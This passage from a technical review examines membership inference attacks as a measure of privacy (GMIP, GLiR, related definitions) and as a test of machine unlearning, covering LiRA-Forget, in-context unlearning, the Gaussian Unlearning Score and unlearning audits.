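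In theory, μ should rise by a factor of √5 to about 2.5 after five steps, which would let an attacker identify more than half of the members at a 1% false positive rate. In practice, the attack improved slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the other two datasets. Leemann and colleagues explain that the model changes so little between steps that each new average mostly repeats the last. GLiR was still up to ten times more reliable than LiRA, which did not work on models trained for only five steps. The audits confirm the one-step formula under ideal conditions, but they do not show whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak for real models.

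### Where the accuracy gain comes from

To compare how the two guarantees affect accuracy, Leemann and colleagues trained models at 20 values of μ between 0.4 and 50, once with enough noise for Gaussian differential privacy and once with enough for GMIP. For most values of μ, the GMIP models were considerably more accurate, which the reported noise levels explain. In the table, the third and fourth columns follow from the formulas above with K = d and no noise, and the last two come from the experiment.

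| Data | Parameters / batch size | μ without noise | Most members an attack can catch at 1% false positives | Lowest tested μ at which GMIP needs no noise | Noise τ for differential privacy at that μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 650 / 400 | 0.79 | 6% | 0.86 | 1.89 |
| Adult | 1,026 / 1,000 | 1.19 | 13% | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Purchase | 2,580 / 795 | 1.45 | 19% | 1.84 | 2.62 |

Below these levels, both guarantees use the same noise. Differential privacy implies GMIP, so Leemann and colleagues calculate the noise each guarantee needs and use the smaller amount for GMIP. At low μ, the smaller amount is always the one for differential privacy. To reach μ = 0.66 on CIFAR-10, for example, the GMIP formula would require τ of about 10.8, five times the 2.13 that differential privacy needs.

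The whole gain therefore comes from cases where GMIP requires no noise, and it equals the difference in accuracy between ordinary and noisy training. GMIP justifies leaving out the noise only if the attacker is as limited as the definition assumes. The same μ is also a weaker guarantee under GMIP, since a model trained without noise has no differential privacy guarantee at any μ.

### Unusual records

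The one-step theorem requires K to be at least as large as the value for any record the attacker might ask about. The experiments set K = d, but d is exactly the average of these values when they are measured from the population mean, whatever the distribution of the gradients. It can therefore be an upper bound only if all records are equally unusual.

If the coordinates of the rescaled gradients were independent and normal, this would matter little. With 650 parameters, K would have a standard deviation of 36 and would rarely exceed 770. Real gradients can vary much more, because a model may fit most records well and a few badly. As an invented example, suppose one record in ten has K = 4d and the others average two thirds of d. In the one-step example with 650 parameters and a batch of 500, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate for every record would catch about 8% of the ordinary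 members and 48% of the unusual ones. The overall rate is 12%, almost exactly what K = d predicts. The published figures may therefore be about right on average but badly wrong for the people most at risk.

*Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) supports this reading. It finds that a record's leakage from a published average depends on the record's Mahalanobis distance from the population, divided by the number of records. K measures the same distance. Clipping limits a gradient's length, but even a short gradient can have a large K if it points in a direction in which other gradients hardly vary. Leemann and colleagues recognise that some gradients may always distort an average enough to be detected, and compare this to the small probability of failure that some versions of differential privacy allow. They also argue that bounding the whole trade-off curve protects "the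 most vulnerable individuals". The theorem supports that claim if K is a true maximum, but the experiments do not use a true maximum.

### Rival definitions and later work

Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, had already defined privacy by the success of membership attacks. Under their definition, the algorithm trains on a random half of a dataset, and no attacker may guess any record's membership correctly with probability above 1/2 + η. This can require far less noise than differential privacy. In a test with synthetic data, differentially private training produced mostly noise at every setting, while their method produced useful estimates once η reached about 0.2, which allows an attacker to be right up to 70% of the time.

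A limit on accuracy can also allow a few members to be exposed with certainty. Izzo and colleagues point out that an algorithm can satisfy their definition even if it occasionally publishes a training record outright. GMIP rules this out for every μ. Under the curve g_μ, an attacker who makes no false accusations cannot identify any members, but a published record would let the attacker identify one without risking a false accusation.

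Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, used a similar attacker, but to explain why companies can use ε of 7 or more and still resist the best attacks in practice, even though such values in theory allow attacks that are right over 99.9% of the time. Their attacker knows 2n records and that a random half of them formed the training data. Their definition, practical membership privacy, limits how much any record's presence can change the probability of any output. For some datasets, a standard private selection method with ε = 7.5 satisfied this definition with a parameter of 0.1, which limits an attacker to 52.5% accuracy. These simulations used training sets of only six records, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of records.

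Lowy and colleagues mention GMIP only briefly, without criticising it. They object that the membership game of Yeom and colleagues protects people only on average, while their own definition covers every record in the set. f-MIP uses the same game and also averages over targets, so the objection applies to it unless K is a true maximum. They also advise against replacing differential privacy with their definition, because an attacker may learn more about the data over time. This warning applies even more to GMIP without noise, which relies entirely on what the attacker does not know about the other records.

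Recent work uses the same Gaussian curve but still assumes the stronger attacker. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for reporting μ because the usual pair, ε and a small failure probability δ, can greatly understate how well an algorithm resists membership attacks. Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion for people used to ε.

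*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) shares GMIP's aim of setting noise by the success of membership attacks, but starts from differentially private training. The user chooses the highest attack accuracy to allow, and a formula gives the noise. With a limit of 55%, an attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached 51.3%. On a linear model with 16 parameters, the attack reached 55.2%, which matched the predicted 54.9% within the margin of error. The GLiR audits also found that the theory was accurate for a simple model and that the attack on a real network fell well short of the limit.

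## Testing unlearning with membership inference, 2023 to 2026

In the work on recourse and GMIP, a successful membership attack is a harm to prevent. From 2023 Pawelczyk also used such attacks to check whether a model still reflects data that the model's owner has agreed to delete. A deletion request may rest on a privacy right, such as the right to be forgotten in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or on a copyright claim.

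Pawelczyk's first paper on deletion, *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023), was still about recourse. He, Leemann and colleagues showed that recourse can stop working when a model's owner deletes even a few records and updates the model. An applicant may do everything the bank advised and still be refused because other people withdrew their data. His later papers are about whether the deletion itself worked.

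### The target of unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen records, the forget set, had never been used. The result is compared with a model retrained from scratch without those records. Because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random, retraining can produce many different models, some more probable than others. An unlearning method succeeds if the models it produces follow nearly the same distribution. Retraining meets this standard by definition but takes too much computation for large models, so most practical methods only approximate it.

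A model's errors on the forget set are a poor guide to whether it has forgotten that data. If the forget set contains every picture of a ship, a model retrained without it should fail on ships. But when the forget set is a few random pictures, the retrained model should still get most of them right, because it has learned from similar ones. An unlearning method that makes the model fail on those pictures has done more than remove their influence.

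### LiRA-Forget

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, first posted in October 2023, turned the definition into a test called LiRA-Forget. It compares two hypotheses about a model f:

- H₀: f comes from retraining without the forget set.
- H₁: f comes from training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set.

Like LiRA, the test does not compare whole models. It looks only at the model's loss on each forgotten record:

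Λ = ∏ p_U(ℓ(f(x), y)) / p_R(ℓ(f(x), y))

The product runs over the records (x, y) in the forget set. p_U describes the losses of unlearned models, and p_R describes those of models never trained on the records. In LiRA, the numerator describes models trained on the record, but here those models have also been put through an unlearning procedure.

To estimate the two distributions, the researchers fine-tuned ten shadow models on random subsets of the data, so that five models trained on each forget set and five did not. For each forget set, they ran the unlearning method on the five models that had trained on it, recorded all ten models' confidence on the forgotten records and fitted a normal distribution to each group.

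An unlearning method passes this test when the attack fails. If unlearning is perfect, the two distributions coincide and the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold. But a weak attack will fail whether or not the model has forgotten anything, and LiRA-Forget estimates a mean and a spread from only five models per group, far fewer than Carlini and colleagues used. A pass on LiRA-Forget is therefore weaker evidence than a failure.

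Kurmanji and colleagues proposed a similar test at about the same time. Hayes and colleagues used it in 2024 to compare existing unlearning methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that this study found that tests without a separate threshold for each record tend to overstate forgetting. LiRA was designed to correct this same weakness of using a single threshold.

### Unlearning in the prompt

LiRA-Forget was built to judge an unlearning method that, unusually, leaves the model's weights unchanged. To "forget" a record, the owner puts it at the start of every prompt with a wrong label, adds two to six other examples with correct labels, and then asks the actual question. For example, if the model was trained on a record that labels Alice's credit score "positive", the prompt labels it "neutral". The wrong label lowers the model's confidence on Alice's record, ideally to the level of a model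 never trained on it. The correctly labeled examples keep that confidence from dropping too far.

The method is sensitive to the number of correct examples in the prompt. In a test on film reviews, the attack's AUC was 0.67 with only two correct examples, compared with 0.58 without unlearning. The wrong label had pushed the model's confidence so low that the forgotten record stood out more than before. The method did much better with four or six examples. It did much worse when the prompt contained a random record in place of the one to be forgotten. Across the classification tasks, the method beat gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, in 14 of 16 comparisons.

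The researchers also tried it on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. With five deletions, the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 2.41% to 1.83%, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.7%. With ten, the share fell from 2.47% to 1.40%, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. Since guessing would catch 1%, the method removed about 40% of the detectable leak with five deletions and 73% with ten. There was little to remove, however, because the attack missed more than 97% of members even before unlearning.

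The method leaves the data in the weights, so anyone who obtains them, or can query the model without the special prompt, has access to the original model. The owner must also keep the records it was asked to delete, because they are now part of every prompt, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes reconstruct prompts from a model's outputs. They present the method as a patch until the owner can update the model or deploy a retrained one, which is reasonable but would not satisfy a person who wants the data gone. It suits owners who can only query a model or who lack the hardware to retrain it. For ten deletions on a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 32 GB of memory, compared with 69 GB for gradient ascent.

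### The Gaussian Unlearning Score

LiRA-Forget takes a lot of computation. The researchers fine-tuned 40 models per dataset to cover four sizes of forget set, and they ended the paper by calling for tests that need less computation. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025, first posted in June 2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues offered a test that needs a single training run. The auditor adds random noise to some training records and keeps a copy of the noise. The owner trains the model and then unlearns those records, and the auditor checks whether the model still responds to the noise.

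Let ξ be the noise added to one picture. Each of its d coordinates is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean picture, a list of d numbers that say how the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The score for that picture is

I = (g · ξ) / (σ‖g‖)

where g · ξ = g₁ξ₁ + … + g_dξ_d and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

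If the model was never trained on ξ, g does not depend on it. Each term gᵢξᵢ is then normal with mean 0 and variance σ²gᵢ². The terms are independent, so their variances add up to σ²‖g‖². Dividing the sum by σ‖g‖ gives a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. This holds exactly for any model, so the auditor knows the score's distribution after perfect unlearning without training shadow models.

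If the model was trained on the noisy picture, the score tends to be negative, because training lowers the loss there and so the loss tends to fall in the direction of the noise. The Gaussian Unlearning Score averages this score over all the noisy records, and its distance from zero measures how much those records still affect the model.

Suppose the auditor plants noise in 100 records, and the scores average −0.40 before unlearning and −0.25 afterwards. The average of 100 independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. An average of −0.40 is therefore four standard deviations below zero, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries, while −0.25 is 2.5 below, which would happen about once in 160. The method has removed some of the influence, but the auditor can still reject the claim that it removed all of it.

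The evidence about any one of those 100 records is weak. By the Gaussian trade-off formula, an average of −0.25 lets an attacker identify only about 1.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The score is much more useful for detecting that something remains in the model than for identifying whose record it is.

The real figures follow the same pattern. With noise in 750 CIFAR-10 pictures, the average was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after one of the better methods, while fresh noise that the model had never seen averaged 0.013. For 750 records the standard deviation of the average is 0.037, so the score after unlearning is still more than six standard deviations from zero. (A comment in the paper's printed algorithm gives the average a standard deviation of 1, which is correct only for a single record.)

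### Eight methods against planted noise

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They also tested most of these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. For text, they added the noise to the numerical representations of the words. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which they consider generous because unlearning is meant to take much less computation than retraining.

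The table gives results for six of the methods on the image classifier, with noise added to 1.5% of the training pictures. Before unlearning, the attack detected 2.8% of the noisy pictures at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | What it does | Test accuracy | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the forget set | 89.9% | 1.0% (ideal) |
| Gradient descent | Keeps training on the remaining data | 90.2% | 2.8% |
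| CFk | Keeps training only the last three layers | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | Retrains the last three layers from scratch | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | Trains on the remaining data and against the forget set | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Trains against the forget set | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | Keeps training on the remaining data with added noise | 87.3% | 1.5% |

Continuing to train on the remaining data had no measurable effect. Gradient ascent removed more but ruined the classifier. Noisy gradient descent came closest to retraining and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but this result did not hold for GPT-2. With noise in 2.5% of the reviews, the attack on GPT-2 identified 14.3% of members at a 10% false positive rate before unlearning and 11.0% after noisy gradient descent. Accuracy fell to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

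Nearly all the unlearning methods tested on the image classifier would have passed the usual loss-threshold attack. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack was barely better than guessing even before unlearning, so it could hardly detect a failure to unlearn. This is a strong argument against using the loss threshold to test unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not run LiRA-Forget on the same models, so the experiment does not show which of their two tests is more sensitive.

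They also tried poisons meant to do damage. One kind lowers overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.6%; gradient descent brought it back to 86.7%, while EUk reduced it further, to 43.3%. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to imitate the original except on the forget set, restored accuracy to 84.2% in the paper's results, although the text says it fails completely here. Another kind of poison makes the model misclassify chosen pictures, or reviews that contain the word "Disney", and no method fully removed its effect. The attack on chosen pictures failed on about 70% of its targets, so those targets can't be used to test unlearning. The paper concludes that current methods are not "ready for prime time" and offer little benefit over retraining.

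The evidence supports that verdict well for poisons, but less clearly for ordinary records. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisons are hard to remove because they shift the model further than clean records do, and in directions that more training on clean data does not correct. If so, a method could fail on poisons and still remove ordinary people's data fairly well. They tested this explanation only on simple linear models and on the damaging poisons, so it may not apply to random noise. The auditor must also plant noise before training to use the score. The score can therefore be used to test a method in advance, but a person who asks for deletion today cannot use it to check whether the owner has complied.

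### An audit with ordinary records

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) test unlearning without planted noise. In each run, they add a random half of a set of candidate records to the training data, train the model and then unlearn that half. An auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which candidates were unlearned and which were never used in training, but may abstain when unsure. If the unlearning is perfect, about half of the guesses should be right.

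This is essentially the same comparison as in LiRA-Forget, with normal distributions fitted to the model's confidence, but it uses 50 calibration runs instead of ten models. The number of correct guesses also gives a lower bound on ε. As in differential privacy, ε limits how much two results can differ, but here the results are those of unlearning and retraining, for any forget set. A high lower bound disproves a claim that the model has forgotten the data.

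On CIFAR-100, with a random forget set, the bound was 81.5 for continued training on the remaining data and 79.5 for a short phase of gradient ascent followed by such training. Continued training alone therefore fails on ordinary pictures as well as on noisy ones. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method with a mathematical guarantee, but its proof requires a convex loss, one with a single valley, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

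These values describe the whole forget set of up to 4,500 pictures, so even a factor as large as e^142.5 can mean that each picture is only moderately exposed. By a rough calculation, the auditor reaches 142.5 by getting about 70% of 3,000 guesses right, which is clear proof that forgetting was incomplete. Results also vary by task, and the bound for gradient ascent on lines from Shakespeare was just 0.17. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that results varied by task.

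Methods whose guarantees do cover neural networks had very low bounds. For one of them, which trains with added noise and limits the size of the weights, the bound stayed near zero at every setting. That agrees with the good results of noisy gradient descent on CIFAR-10, but it is weak evidence of forgetting. The bound was near zero even at ε = 100,000, where the guarantee is meaningless, so the attack may have been too weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and on simple convex problems they found a much smaller gap between the guarantee and the bound.

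### How the tests descend from the earlier work

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) contains the clearest statement of how these tests are related. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and ran ten experiments during that single training run. In one, they added Gaussian noise to the text's numerical representations and tested for it with the score described above. They state that this test builds on both the GMIP paper and the poisoning paper, and they use the same Gaussian trade-off curve.

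This experiment involved no unlearning, so the score served only as a membership test. It detected more than 1% of the noisy texts at a 1% false positive rate, and noise planted late in training was easier to detect. For texts the model saw only once, the noise test also outperformed an attack that looks for a planted rare word, while a loss-based attack on unmarked text detected nothing. The comparison favours the noise test because it uses the model's gradients and the exact noise, while the other two need only the loss. The results therefore show which test works best for an auditor but give little indication of what an outsider could learn.

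The links between the earlier papers are looser. *In-Context Unlearning* takes its statistic from LiRA. It cites Leemann and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues for judging attacks by their true positive rate at low false positive rates. The poisoning paper cites the GMIP paper for the Gaussian trade-off curve, which closely matches the measured results. It also gives LiRA-Forget as an example of the compute-intensive shadow-model tests that the new score avoids.

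The Gaussian score and GLiR share a similarity not described in these citations. Both tests use gradients and replace shadow models with a formula for the results expected from non-members. GLiR's formula is approximate because it relies on large batches and an estimate of how gradients vary, whereas the Gaussian score's is exact because the auditor generated the noise. But the Gaussian score works only on records the auditor has marked in advance.

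The 2022 recourse attack is less closely related to the unlearning tests. Neither *In-Context Unlearning* nor the poisoning paper cites it, although both cite the 2023 paper on recourse and deletion. Like LiRA-Forget, the attack uses LiRA's method of judging each record against shadow models.
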